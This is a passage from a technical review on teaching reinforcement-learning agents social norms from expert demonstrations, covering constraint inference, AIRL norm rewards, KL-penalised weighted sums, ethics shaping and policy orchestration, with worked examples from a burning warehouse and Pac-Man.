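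In a new environment, the second path might be worth only 8. An agent that treats the first path as forbidden still takes the second. An agent that applies the penalty values the first path at 10 − 1.5 = 8.5, so it takes the first. We cannot tell from the original demonstrations which agent is following the expert's norm, because the expert never faced a situation where the two explanations would lead to different choices.

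Peschl raises another difficulty with norms that tolerate some violations. The designer has to learn the cost of each violation and also decide how much total cost is acceptable. In his example, a safe option has a cost of 0, a more rewarding one has a cost of 1, the true limit is 0.5, and the agent sees only noisy estimates of the costs. Under his formula, even with the best possible limit, the agent chooses correctly 71 per cent of the time if the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, and 48 per cent if it is 1. In practice the designer would not know the best limit either. Scobee and Sastry avoid the problem by allowing no violations. Peschl instead learns a norm reward, which leaves the designer to choose its weight.

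### Situations the expert never met

Demonstrations cover only some of what could happen. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a single recorded path that is consistent with three different forbidden regions. Scobee and Sastry point out that if the algorithm could forbid any combination of states and actions, the best fit would always be to forbid everything absent from the demonstrations. To prevent this, their algorithm adds prohibitions one at a time and stops early, which favours short lists.

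The problem persists in recent work. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, simulated two kinds of expert on a grid of grass, rocks, water and plain ground. One preferred grass and the other rocks, but neither could enter the water. From ten demonstrations of each, the method correctly marked the water as forbidden but also marked several harmless cells that neither expert had visited. The share of such mistakes rose slightly when the grid grew from 5 × 5 to 10 × 10 with the same number of demonstrations.

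The opposite mistake is to miss a norm because the expert had no reason to break it. If the bystander stands in a side room that the expert never needs to enter, the recordings look the same whether or not the expert would have walked into the bystander. An agent with a different task may well have to enter that room. Constraint inference detects a prohibition only where breaking it would have helped with the task, so demonstrations from those situations are the most useful.

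### Experts who slip

So far the expert has always or nearly always kept the norm. How much a lapse matters depends on the method. With a maximum-entropy reward, one collision in ten trips leaves a moderate penalty on collisions. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm cannot forbid anything that appears in a demonstration, so a single collision prevents it from prohibiting collisions. Shah and colleagues' method has the same limitation, which they illustrate with a speed limit that drivers generally respect but occasionally break.

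A designer could delete the recordings that contain violations, but someone would have to recognise the violations first. Harm to bystanders is easy to recognise, but when nobody can state the norm clearly, the person checking the recordings needs much of the knowledge that the demonstrations were supposed to supply. Peschl did not face this difficulty because he trained his expert on the norm and could count its rescues.

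### What more experts and environments add

Recording more people in the same corridor gives a better estimate of how often they go around, but it does not separate the penalty from the effort, because everyone faces the same choice. Changing the corridor is more informative. If the bystander leaves and the expert still takes the detour on 27 per cent of trips, the effort of the detour is about 1.0, and the penalty must be 3.2. If the bystander cannot leave, the researcher could double the length of the detour. If the share of detours then falls from 90 to 77 per cent, the gap between penalty and effort has dropped from 2.2 to 1.2, so the extra distance added 1.0 of effort. If effort is proportional to distance, the original detour also required 1.0. Both calculations assume that the expert acts with the same consistency throughout.

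Rolland and colleagues give the exact condition for identifying a reward from two experts who follow it in different environments or discount the future differently. Each expert's behaviour leaves one unknown number v(s) per state, which makes 2|S| unknowns, where |S| is the number of states. The reward inferred from each expert must be the same for every action in every state, which gives a set of linear equations in these unknowns. The equations determine the reward, except for a constant added everywhere, if and only if they have rank 2|S| − 1, meaning that this many of them are independent. Two experts with the same discount in the same environment cannot meet this condition unless there is only one state.

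Rolland and colleagues prove that when an environment has a variable that nothing else affects, such as the weather, some parts of the reward stay hidden however many experts there are. An expert might value sunshine highly, but no action brings more of it, so the preference never shows in behaviour. This gap is harmless as long as the agent cannot change the weather either. Rolland and colleagues also show that a reward can sometimes be good enough to train an optimal agent in a new environment even if it is not fully determined.

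These theorems assume that the experts' policies are fully known and that both experts want the same things. Shah and colleagues address the case where experts have different tastes, as real people do. Their method takes unlabelled demonstrations, estimates how likely each one is to come from each type of expert, and fits a separate set of preferences to each type. It then searches for prohibitions that make the whole collection more probable. The mix of tastes helps because one expert visits cells that the other avoids out of preference, so those cells no longer look forbidden.

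Modelling the two types separately added little. Over 50 repetitions, 86 per cent of the inferred prohibitions were real with one type and 87 per cent with two. The share of real prohibitions that the method found rose from 94 to 96 per cent. Both differences are small compared with the variation between runs. Shah and colleagues also report a mean squared error of 0.027, against 0.25 and 0.36 for two older methods, but their method scored about the same with a single type. Separating the experts' tastes therefore probably does not explain the advantage over the older methods. The user also has to specify the number of types in advance, which is harder for a street full of people than for a simulation with two types.

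### Habits mistaken for norms

Even if every expert avoids the same act in every environment, the reason may not be a norm. Scobee and Sastry give the example of a car that never exceeds 100 km/h because of a speed limit and never accelerates faster than 4 m/s² because its engine is too weak. Their framework treats both as constraints of the same kind. A car with a stronger engine should keep the first constraint and drop the second, but the recordings do not show which one comes from the speed limit and which from the engine.

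Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022), in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, object that learning from people may also align an agent with human habits without making it ethical. They consider this especially serious for norms that allow no exceptions, such as the rule that a robot sent to buy something must not steal it. They argue that observation is not enough for these norms, and that the designer has to start from an explicit philosophical account of the value.

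One expert's demonstrations also cannot show whether a good act was a duty or went beyond duty. An expert who rescues all six workers behaves the same way whether obliged to save every one or doing more than anyone could demand. The difference matters to an agent that has to choose between saving the sixth worker and dealing with the fire.

Bicchieri's account suggests testing whether behaviour changes when researchers change people's beliefs about what others do and expect. A habit such as brushing one's teeth should stay the same. A recording of movements on a grid does not show these beliefs, so researchers would have to ask people about them, as the interviewers did with the landlords.

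## Adding the norm reward to the task reward

Suppose a designer accepts a norm reward f in spite of these doubts, and wants an agent that keeps the norm and also does its job. Training requires a single number for each step. The simplest way to get one is a weighted sum of the two rewards:

reward = λ·r_P + (1 − λ)·f

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the agent trains on the task reward alone, and at λ = 0 it trains on the norm reward alone and learns to imitate the expert. In between, λ determines how much extra task reward makes up for losing one point of norm reward. It takes one point at λ = 0.5 and four at λ = 0.2.

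### Training in two stages or in one loop

In his thesis, Peschl trains the agent in two stages:

1. Run AIRL on the demonstrations. Keep f, and discard the agent that trained alongside the classifier.
2. Choose a value of λ and train a new agent on the weighted sum, with f fixed.
3. Repeat step 2 for other values of λ and compare the resulting agents.

Both stages use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard training algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. In the warehouse, AIRL ran for 3 million steps and each new agent for 6 million, so trying ten weights would take 63 million steps.

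In the May 2021 abstract, Peschl trained the agent on the task reward and the current f together in a single loop, while the classifier was still learning. This needs fewer steps, but f has to be learned again for every new value of λ. Peschl used one million steps per weight.

The two schemes also produce different norm rewards. In the first stage of the thesis method, the agent only imitates, so it ends up visiting the same states as the expert. Ideally f then approaches log π_E(a | s), the logarithm of the expert's probability for each action. In the single loop the agent also pursues the task, which takes it to places where the expert spent little time. The best possible classifier then gives

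f(s, a) = log π_E(a | s) + log(d_E(s) / d(s))

where d_E(s) and d(s) are the shares of time that the expert and the agent spend in state s. Suppose the agent spends half its time on the extinguisher's cell and the expert one step in 36. The second term then subtracts about 2.9 from f for every step there. Firefighting breaks no norm, but the norm reward penalises it because the expert did so little of it. The designer has to offset this with a higher λ.

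### The sum as a penalty for departing from the expert

Peschl points out that training on the weighted sum can also be understood as maximising the task return minus a penalty for behaving differently from the expert. The penalty uses the KL divergence between the agent's distribution over trajectories and the one that the maximum-entropy model assigns to the expert. To compute it, one divides a trajectory's probability under the agent's policy by its probability under the model, takes the logarithm, and averages the result over the trajectories that the agent produces.

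Under the agent's policy, the probability of a trajectory is the product of the transition probabilities and the action probabilities π(a | s). Under the model, it is the same transition probabilities times exp(sum of f) / Z. The transition probabilities cancel in the division, which leaves

KL = average of [sum of (log π − f)] + log Z

Subtracting β times this from the task return gives

average of [sum of (r_P + β·f − β·log π)] − β·log Z

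Now set β = (1 − λ)/λ and multiply everything by λ. Neither this nor the constant log Z affects which policy is best. The agent therefore maximises

average of [sum of (λ·r_P + (1 − λ)·f − (1 − λ)·log π)]

The first two terms are the weighted sum. The third is an entropy bonus, which rewards the agent for acting unpredictably. The equivalence is exact only if this bonus has the same weight as the norm reward, 1 − λ. The penalty strength β is 4 at λ = 0.2, 1 at λ = 0.5 and about 0.11 at λ = 0.9.

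The same algebra applies to several experts. Peschl and colleagues prove that an agent minimises the weighted average of its KL divergences from the experts if it trains on a weighted sum of norm rewards, with weights that add up to one and an entropy bonus of weight one. In the corridor, if one expert goes around the bystander 90 per cent of the time and another does so 99 per cent, then with equal weights the agent's gap is the average of theirs, about 3.4, and it goes around 97 per cent of the time.

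Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Policy Gradient*, reach the equivalence from the opposite direction. They start with a trained policy whose reward is unknown, then train on a new reward with a KL penalty for moving away from the old policy. This amounts to adding the old policy's unknown reward to the new one only if the old policy is optimal for its reward plus an entropy bonus, that bonus has the same weight in both rounds of training, and the two rewards are weighted equally.

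### What happens when the entropy weight does not match

In the corridor, with a single choice between two routes and f = log π_E, the best policy under an exact KL penalty has a simple form:

π(route) is proportional to π_E(route) × exp(r_P(route) / β)

The agent starts from the expert's habits and shifts them towards whatever the task rewards. Suppose the expert goes around the bystander on 90 per cent of trips, and the detour lowers the task reward by 1.0. The table gives the share of trips on which the agent does the same, first with the matching entropy weight and then with a fixed weight of 0.05.

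| λ | β | Entropy weight 1 − λ | Entropy weight 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 | 88% | nearly 100% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 77% | nearly 100% |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 14% | under 0.1% |

With the matching weight, the agent's compliance with the norm declines gradually as λ rises and never exceeds the expert's. With the small weight, the agent keeps the norm almost perfectly until λ reaches about 0.69 and then breaks it almost every time.

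Peschl's thesis lists an entropy weight of 0.05 for the second stage of training. The formula in the 2021 abstract instead gives the entropy term the matching weight, which would be 0.8 at λ = 0.2, or 16 times as large. The thesis experiment can still be read as using a KL penalty, but the penalty strength is 0.05 / 0.2 = 0.25, and the agent is compared with an imaginary expert whose preferences are all 16 times as strong. If the real expert goes around the bystander nine times in ten, the imaginary one almost always does.

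Even the right entropy weight may not be enough, because of how programs apply it. Wang and colleagues explain that the common version of PPO credits an action only with the entropy of the current step, whereas the objective also includes the entropy of every later step. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, their corrected version averaged about 4,990 over five seeds, and the common version about 3,290. The correction may not account for the whole difference, because the two versions used different entropy weights and their scores varied widely.

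Training also stops short of the best policy in practice. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026), a theoretical paper on adversarial imitation, gives an identity for this loss when the KL penalty is exact. An agent's shortfall equals the penalty strength times the KL divergence between its policy and the best one, summed over the states that the agent itself visits. In the corridor at λ = 0.5, the best agent goes around in 77 per cent of cases. An agent that copies the expert and goes around in 90 per cent of cases does nearly as well, falling short by about 0.06 points.

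### Results in the burning warehouse

In the thesis, Peschl trained agents with values of λ from roughly 0.1 to 0.35 and measured each over 100 episodes. With λ near 0.2, the agent reliably saved all six workers and spent the rest of its time on the extinguisher's cell. It spent far less time there when λ was 0.15 or less, and no longer saved everyone when λ was 0.25 or more.

The 2022 paper gives exact figures for the same warehouse, although it sets the weight from a user's comparisons. The agent saved 5.76 workers on average and spent about 40 of the 75 steps on the extinguisher. This is probably close to the best possible, because the expert's rescues took about 24 steps in the thesis's example and the walk to the corner takes up to ten more, which leaves 41. The agent that keeps the norm spends about 25 fewer steps fighting the fire than one that ignores the workers.

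In the 2021 abstract, which used human demonstrations and longer episodes, Peschl found that the agent could pursue the task while following the norm when the norm reward had a weight of 0.1. This corresponds to λ = 0.9 in the convention used here. The task reward therefore had nine times the weight of the norm reward, whereas in the thesis the norm reward had four times the weight of the task reward.

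The entropy term may explain part of this difference. After the last rescue, the thesis expert moves at random. Assume that it chooses all nine actions equally often, so that f favours none of them. Seven of the nine actions keep an agent in the corner: the four interactions, doing nothing, and the two moves into a wall. An agent that stays there and chooses equally among these seven has an entropy of ln 7 instead of ln 9, a loss of 0.25 per step. At λ = 0.2, a step on the extinguisher adds 0.02 to the weighted sum. With an entropy weight of 0.05, the lost entropy subtracts only 0.013, so the agent does better to stay. With the matching weight of 0.8, it would subtract 0.20, and the agent would do better to move at random like the expert and leave the fire burning.

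By the same calculation, an agent with the matching entropy weight would stay at the extinguisher only if λ were above about 0.7. The abstract's value of 0.9 is consistent with this, but the two experiments also differ in their demonstrations, their training schemes and the scale of f, and the abstract does not give the size of the task reward.

Peschl concludes that the expert can behave in ways unrelated to the task without the final agent having to do the same. This was easy to achieve in his experiment because the expert moved at random once the rescues were over. Suppose it had instead headed for an exit on 99 per cent of its remaining steps. Standing on the extinguisher would then have a log-probability of −4.6 or lower. At λ = 0.2, the agent would lose about 3.7 points per step in return for a task reward of 0.02, so it would leave. A designer who records real firefighters should therefore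 check what they do when nobody needs rescuing, because f will reward that too.

The useful range of λ is also narrow, and it moves with the scale of f. If f doubled, an agent with λ = 0.2 would weigh the two rewards as if λ were 0.11, and it would neglect the fire. If f halved, the effective value would be 0.33, and the agent would abandon workers. Because the scale of AIRL's rewards is unstable, Peschl warns that a slight change in the demonstrations can make an earlier search for λ useless. A weighted sum also cannot produce some worthwhile compromises between task and norm at any value of λ.

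### What goes wrong when an agent trains on f again

While AIRL is running, it tends to correct errors in f. If f is too high for some state, the agent goes there more often. The classifier then receives many of the agent's steps from that state and few of the expert's, and its next update lowers f. Once the designer freezes f, this correction stops, and a new agent that finds an overvalued state can keep returning to it for the rest of its training.

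The new agent is likely to find such states because pursuing the task takes it away from the expert's paths. For example, it may stand on the extinguisher while four workers are still waiting, which a dedicated rescuer hardly ever does. The classifier's loss includes only steps that the expert or the agent took during AIRL, so elsewhere f depends only on how the network extrapolates. Even 2,000 demonstrations contain only 150,000 steps, while the warehouse has tens of millions of states.

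The agent explores more widely at the start of AIRL, when it still acts almost at random. Implementations often keep this early experience and continue to train the classifier on it. Peschl used only the agent's latest steps, in larger batches, because this worked well enough for imitation. As a result, f could drift in states that the agent visited only early on.

Small errors in f matter because the task reward is small. At λ = 0.2, a step on the extinguisher earns a weighted task reward of 0.02, and f has a weight of 0.8. An error of 0.025 in f can therefore cancel the task reward for that step.

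Peschl and colleagues found that performance fell when they trained new agents on rewards from AIRL. They think the learned reward is entangled with the states that the original imitator visited, and they note that Adam Gleave and Oliver Habryka saw the same effect in 2018. They do not say how large the loss was. It cannot have been severe in the warehouse, where the final agent still saved 5.76 of six workers. But the warehouse is an easy test, because the new agent works in the same building as the expert, and the expert's random wandering covers much of the floor.

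The function f also remains tied to the expert's environment. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, describes a fully trained f as the optimal advantage function, which compares the long-run value of an action with the value of the state in which the agent takes it. Fu and colleagues prove that a reward must depend on the state alone to stay valid under every possible set of transition probabilities. This limitation would matter to a designer who moved the agent to another building, but it probably does not explain a loss of performance in the warehouse, where the transitions stay the same.

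### Keeping the penalty sensible in unfamiliar states

The single loop is one possible remedy, because the classifier keeps correcting f in the states that the new agent visits. But it also penalises the agent just for being in those states, as in the extinguisher example.

A designer can also leave out inverse reinforcement learning. Ideally, f equals log π_E, as *Demonstration-efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (2020) also notes, so the designer can train a network to predict the expert's actions directly and use the logarithm of its predicted probabilities as the norm reward. Adding this to the task reward then gives the task reward with a KL penalty at each step.

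*On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu et al., 2022) examined this approach on simulated robots, including a hand that has to open a door. The network outputs a bell curve over possible movements, with a mean μ₀ and a standard deviation σ₀. Away from the demonstrations, σ₀ shrank almost to zero, though it should be large there because nobody knows what the expert would do. The network had been trained only to fit the demonstrations, so its predictions elsewhere were both poor and extremely confident.

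The KL penalty contains the term (μ − μ₀)² / (2σ₀²), where μ is the mean of the agent's own bell curve. If the two means differ by 1, this term is 2 when σ₀ is 0.5, but 200 when σ₀ is 0.05. The penalty for departing from the expert model is therefore heaviest where the model is least reliable. Rudner and colleagues found that this made learning slow and unstable. Setting a minimum for σ₀ keeps the penalty from becoming extremely large, but the penalty still draws the agent towards poor actions. They instead modelled the expert with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data, and agents did much better on a range of movement tasks.

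Rudner and colleagues wanted agents to learn faster, and a weak penalty in unfamiliar states helps with that, but it is also a risk when the penalty is meant to enforce a norm. Suppose a bystander stands in a room that the expert never entered, and a suitably uncertain model gives a 10 per cent probability to walking into the bystander. The penalty for that action is β × ln 10, or about 0.6 points at λ = 0.8, so any larger task reward would outweigh it. If the model gave the collision a probability of one in a thousand, the penalty would rise to 1.7 points, but nothing in the demonstrations supports that probability.

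Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that the problem gets worse as agents become more capable. They consider a KL penalty towards a Bayesian model that assigns probabilities to many hypotheses about how a trusted person behaves, and prove that this penalty does not reliably control an advanced agent. Current systems are too weak to fail in exactly this way, but they fine-tuned a language model and found signs that the result may apply in practice. They propose, so far only in theory, replacing the rule "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do", so that doubt about whether the trusted person would take an action counts against it. In the warehouse, a cautious rule like this might also keep the agent away from the extinguisher, since the expert gave no sign of wanting to stand there.

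Wang and colleagues tested a more practical remedy, which gives the expert's log-probabilities and the entropy bonus separate weights. They first trained policies for three simulated robots and then added a new demand to each. HalfCheetah had to limit the angle of a hind-leg joint, as if a motor had broken. Hopper, a one-legged robot, had to jump higher, and Ant, a four-legged one, had to move sideways as well as forwards. The adaptation methods used only the new reward and the old policy. The table shows the sum of the old and new rewards. Its final column is for an agent trained on both true rewards.

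| Robot | Old policy, unchanged | KL penalty | Separate weights | Both rewards known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5,357 | 5,419 | 5,488 | 5,556 |
| Hopper | 5,134 | 3,864 | 4,401 | 5,143 |
| Ant | 4,875 | 4,019 | 5,568 | 6,185 |

On Hopper, adapting the policy with a KL penalty was clearly worse than not adapting it. Ant's average also fell, but its scores varied so much between episodes that the drop may be due to chance. Wang and colleagues attribute the poor results to the old policies, which were neither optimal nor random in the way the equivalence requires. Separate weights did better than the KL penalty on all three robots, but were still worse than no adaptation on Hopper. In these runs, the old policy's log-probabilities had between 1.3 and 100 times the weight they had under the KL penalty.

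These tests favour the KL penalty in one respect, because the old policy was available in full and didn't have to be inferred from a few recordings. Human experts are also unlikely to be optimal, or to act randomly in the way the model assumes, so there is little reason to insist on matching weights for them. Peschl's thesis had in effect already used separate weights, 0.8 for the norm reward and 0.05 for entropy. Separate weights do add a second number to tune.

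### The same objective in language-model fine-tuning

Developers often fine-tune language models with the same objective. After learning to predict human text, a model trains to maximise a reward minus β times its KL divergence from the original model. The original model corresponds to the expert, and the reward to the task reward. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak and Perez, 2022) shows that maximising the reward alone makes the model degenerate and lose the variety of its original text. With the penalty, training amounts to updating a prior belief, the original model, on evidence from the reward. This is the corridor formula with texts in place of routes. Wang and colleagues add that the result maximises the new reward plus a hidden reward behind human language, if people write roughly as the maximum-entropy model predicts and the original model has learned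 this well. Language-model developers do not have to infer f, because the original model gives the probability of every word. But their reward is often estimated from people's preferences, so the penalty also has to limit how far the model can exploit errors in it. In the warehouse, the task reward is reliable and the expert is estimated. Many of the people who wrote a language model's training text also break norms, whereas Peschl could choose an expert who saved everyone.

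## Guiding single actions or switching between policies instead

A weighted sum applies the norm reward at every step, so the agent loses reward for every departure from the expert's behavior, including harmless ones such as standing at the extinguisher. Two earlier methods are more selective. Wu and Lin's ethics shaping changes the task reward only for actions that people almost always or almost never take, and Noothigattu and colleagues' policy orchestration switches between a task policy and a norm policy.

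### Ethics shaping

Wu and Lin start from recordings of people and count how often they took each action in each state. They turn the counts into a model of the human policy, Pr_H, with a formula from earlier research on human feedback:

Pr_H(a | s) is proportional to C^Δ(a) × (1 − C)^(sum of Δ over the other actions)

Δ(a) is the count for action a minus the average count in that state. Wu and Lin set C, the designer's confidence in the data, to 0.95. Since the Δs in a state add up to zero, the formula simplifies to (C / (1 − C))^Δ(a), or 19^Δ(a). Each additional record of an action therefore makes it 19 times as probable relative to the others.

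The method then compares this model with the agent's current policy, Pr_Q, and adds a shaping reward H to the task reward:

- H = −cₙ × KL, if the agent is more likely than people to take the action and Pr_H is below a low threshold;
- H = +cₚ × KL, if the agent is less likely than people to take the action and Pr_H is above a high threshold;
- H = 0 otherwise.

KL is the divergence of the agent's policy from the human policy in that state, and cₙ and cₚ set the strength of the penalties and bonuses, respectively.

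Suppose the milk-fetching robot is next to a quiet baby, and the model assigns a probability of 1 per cent to stepping on the baby and 33 per cent to each of the other three moves. If an untrained robot chooses all four moves equally often, the KL divergence is about 0.6. If the robot has learned to step on the baby 97 per cent of the time, the divergence is about 4.3. With cₙ = 1, the penalties equal these divergences. If the robot steps on the baby no more often than people do, the penalty is zero.

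This makes H change during training, unlike the frozen norm reward in Peschl's thesis. The penalty shrinks as the agent improves, so a small cₙ may leave the norm only partly enforced. If the detour around the baby loses the robot two points, a penalty with cₙ = 1 no longer offsets that loss once the robot crosses on fewer than about 58 per cent of visits. With cₙ = 10, the figure is about 12 per cent. Wu and Lin tried various values of cₙ and cₚ and reported the best results. A designer doing the same would need some way to count violations.

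The thresholds are the main advantage over a weighted sum. After the last rescue, the warehouse expert moves at random. An accurate model of those moves would put none of the nine actions beyond either threshold, so the agent could stay at the extinguisher without a penalty.

### Milk, cats and lost pedestrians

Wu and Lin tested the method in three simulations. They trained agents with SARSA, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-run value of each action, and compared agents with and without shaping. They present the results as learning curves, without stating the final figures.

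In the milk-fetching task, the agent with shaping learned over 1,000 runs to hurt fewer quiet babies and comfort more crying ones. It comforted more babies than the simulated random walkers because it learned to plan a route past several, while the walkers reacted only to babies next to them. In a separate set of 150 runs, shaping had little effect on how quickly the agent learned to reach the milk.

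In the second simulation, the agent drives faster than the surrounding traffic and can go straight or change lanes. The task reward is −20 for a collision and +0.5 for driving straight. Some lanes contain injured cats, which do not affect the reward. Over 150 runs, Wu and Lin found that the agent with shaping hit far fewer cats than the agent without it. They found no significant difference in collisions or total reward, even though the simulated drivers it learned from put avoiding cats ahead of avoiding other cars.

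The third simulation replaces the cats with elderly people with dementia who are trapped in traffic. The agent rescues them by driving through their position, which takes no time. This is harder than avoiding cats, which a driver can do in several ways, because there is only one way to reach a person. The agent with shaping rescued many more people and had about as many collisions, but its total reward was slightly lower. Each lane change loses the agent 0.5 points, so 40 lane changes reduce the reward as much as one collision.

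### When people act for practical reasons

The formula for H does not account for motives, so it can misclassify a practical habit that everyone shares, such as avoiding puddles, as a norm. If nearly all shoppers take a basket at the entrance, a supermarket robot with its own tray will earn a bonus for taking one too.

The way the model converts counts into probabilities makes such mistakes more likely. Suppose that 12 of 20 people walk around a puddle and 8 walk through it. If Pr_H were the share of people who chose each action, both choices would fall between the thresholds, and H would be zero. But the formula makes walking around 19⁴, or about 130,000, times as probable as walking through. It therefore treats a modest preference as near-unanimous and penalises the agent for something that 40 per cent of people did. This happens because the formula assumes that each state has exactly one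 right action, so it treats every additional record as further evidence of which action that is.

Random walkers should also produce uneven counts by chance, but these evidently did little harm in the milk task. This may be because the resulting bonuses and penalties did not consistently push the agent in one direction, whereas a shared practical habit would.

Wu and Lin suggest keeping only the most recent records for each state, so that the model drops norms that people have abandoned, which would also limit the counts. They present this as an answer to the criticism that inverse reinforcement learning cannot handle norms with a complex structure in time. Discarding old records helps when a norm changes, but some norms depend on what happened earlier, such as returning a borrowed tool. If the state contains only the agent's position, the agent cannot use records of recent behaviour in that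 position to determine whether it has borrowed anything.

Guiding single actions works better for norms that take several steps to fulfil. Peschl points out in his May 2021 abstract that an earlier method, which blocks single harmful actions, cannot directly handle constraints that unfold over time. Blocking one bad move will not make an agent cross a warehouse to rescue someone, but a bonus for the final step can, because the learning algorithm passes the bonus's value back to the earlier steps.

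A more basic limit is that the method must count actions separately in every state. That is easy for the milk-fetching robot's 100 positions, but most states of the burning warehouse would have no recorded actions. For the driving tasks, Wu and Lin described each situation with 17 hand-chosen features. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) observe that methods for training norm-sensitive agents still tend to suit modest state spaces, and they adapt one such method to deep learning.

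### Two policies for Pac-Man

Noothigattu and colleagues tested policy orchestration on Pac-Man, a video game in which Pac-Man eats dots in a maze while ghosts chase him. Eating one of two special capsules makes the ghosts "scared" for 40 frames, when Pac-Man can eat them. The researchers chose not eating ghosts as the norm, although each ghost is worth 200 points.

They trained the task policy on the ordinary game score. The demonstrator for the norm was a program that they trained on the game score with an extra penalty of 1,000 points per ghost. They then made it choose a random action 3 per cent of the time to imitate human error. They used an older, linear form of inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward from 100 of its games, and trained the norm policy on that reward.

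As a check, they also inferred a reward from 100 games played by the task policy. The table compares the results with the game's own rewards. In the rescaled columns, each set of inferred values is multiplied by a constant so that their absolute values have the same sum as the game's. Noothigattu and colleagues rescaled the norm reward in a similar way before using it.

| Event | Game reward | Inferred from task policy, rescaled | Inferred from demonstrator | Inferred from demonstrator, rescaled |
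|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eating a dot | +10 | +2 | +0.00284 | +3 |
| Winning | +500 | +122 | +0.05507 | +53 |
| Losing to a ghost | −500 | −837 | −0.23434 | −225 |
| Eating a scared ghost | +200 | +249 | −0.97059 | −930 |

The inferred reward clearly captures the norm, since eating a ghost now carries the largest penalty, but its proportions are less accurate. Eating a ghost is 80 times as bad as eating a dot is good under the demonstrator's real reward, and about 340 times as bad under the inferred one. The method also had a lot of help, because it only had to weigh the four events in the table. Noothigattu and colleagues chose these events because they determine the game's score, apart from a one-point penalty per step. The list therefore already included "ghosts eaten", but a designer who cannot state a norm may not know which events to list.

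In Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, the objection is that the inferred reward mixes task rewards with the intended moral penalty. It does include points for dots and for winning, so combining it with the game score counts those twice. The effect is small here. With a weight of 0.6 on the task, a dot is worth about 7.1 points in the combined reward, against 6 without the double counting. (Knoks and Slavkovik print the inferred reward for winning as 0.5507, ten times too large, but their argument does not depend on it.)

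The mixture makes the norm policy a good player. Across 100 games, the norm policy averaged 1,269 points and ate 0.03 ghosts per game. The task policy averaged 1,676 points, with a best game of 2,144. The maximum possible score is 2,170, or 1,370 without eating ghosts.

### How the bandit chooses

A contextual bandit is a learner that repeatedly picks one of several options, using a description of the current situation, and learns from the payoff of the option it picked. Here the options are the two policies. The description consists of a constant and Pac-Man's distance from the nearest scared ghost, so the predicted payoff of each policy is

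b + m × distance

with separate values of b and m for the task policy and the norm policy. The bandit starts out uncertain about these values and represents its beliefs about them as bell curves. At each step of training:

1. It draws plausible values of b and m for each policy from the bell curves.
2. It calculates both predicted payoffs and selects the policy with the higher one.
3. Pac-Man takes the action that this policy recommends.
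4. The bandit calculates the actual payoff and updates its beliefs about the policy it selected.

The random draws make the bandit try both policies while its estimates are uncertain. As the estimates become more precise, it increasingly selects the policy that has worked better in similar situations. This procedure is called Thompson sampling.

With λ as the weight on the task, the payoff is

λ·(r_P + γ·V_P(s′)) + (1 − λ)·(f + γ·V_f(s′))

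V_P(s′) is the expected task return from the next state under the task policy, and V_f(s′) is the expected norm return from that state under the norm policy. Without these terms, the bandit would ignore all later consequences of an action. Both values are somewhat optimistic, however, because each is calculated as if its own policy had full control from the next step onwards.

Noothigattu and colleagues use λ for the weight on the norm, so the λ values below are one minus theirs. They trained the bandit for 100 games at each weight and tested it on another 100. The agent ate many ghosts when λ was 0.785 or above and almost none when it was below 0.78.

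A rough calculation explains this sudden change. Eating a ghost adds 200 points to the task reward and subtracts about 930 from the norm reward, so the two balance when 200λ = 930(1 − λ), or λ ≈ 0.82. This is close to the observed value, even though the calculation leaves out everything that happens afterward. These amounts are the same for every ghost, so when λ crosses the threshold, the decision changes for all of them at once.

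At moderate weights, the bandit learned to use the norm policy whenever at least one ghost was scared and the task policy the rest of the time. This makes sense because Pac-Man cannot break the norm when there is no scared ghost to eat.

### Legibility against flexibility

Noothigattu and colleagues considered two other ways to combine the task and the norm. One was to add the rewards, as in the weighted sum. The other was to pool recordings of the task policy with those of the demonstrator and infer a single reward from all of them. Pooling can easily erase a norm. In the corridor, the expert goes around the bystander on nine of ten trips. If those trips are pooled with ten by an agent that always walks through the bystander, only nine of the 20 are detours, so the inferred reward would slightly favour walking through.

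They chose to combine policies because this shows which policy is in control at every step, and the bandit's few coefficients show why that policy was chosen. They did not compare the three approaches experimentally.

This legibility helps designers find faults. If Pac-Man eats a ghost, a log of the bandit's choices shows whether the norm policy made a mistake or the bandit had put the task policy in charge. The designer can then retrain only the part that failed. With a weighted sum, the designer can record both rewards at every step but can't tell from the record which one led to the action, because a single policy has merged their influence. Trying another value of λ also takes less training with switching, because only the bandit needs retraining, whereas a weighted sum needs a new agent for every weight.

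The log does not show why a policy recommended a particular action, though, and Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that the policies may not be interpretable. The switching rule is also clear partly because the designers gave the bandit little besides the distance to the nearest scared ghost, which already indicates when the norm applies. In the warehouse, the distance to the nearest worker might serve the same purpose, but it would be harder to choose the bandit's inputs for a norm that nobody can state.

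The price of legibility is that the agent can take only actions that one of the two policies recommends. Suppose a warehouse agent has three routes, with the following total rewards:

| Route | Norm reward | Task reward | Sum with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Middle | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Right | 0 | 10 | 5 |

The norm policy goes left and the task policy goes right, so a bandit that chooses between them cannot learn to take the middle route. An agent trained on the weighted sum will take it. Noothigattu and colleagues note this restriction and suggest more sophisticated ways of mixing policies as future work.

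Another difficulty is that neither policy plans for the switch. A task policy might detour to a capsule to eat the ghosts afterwards. Once the ghosts are scared, the norm policy takes over and avoids them, so the detour is wasted. A single policy trained on both rewards would learn to skip the capsule unless it was useful for something else.

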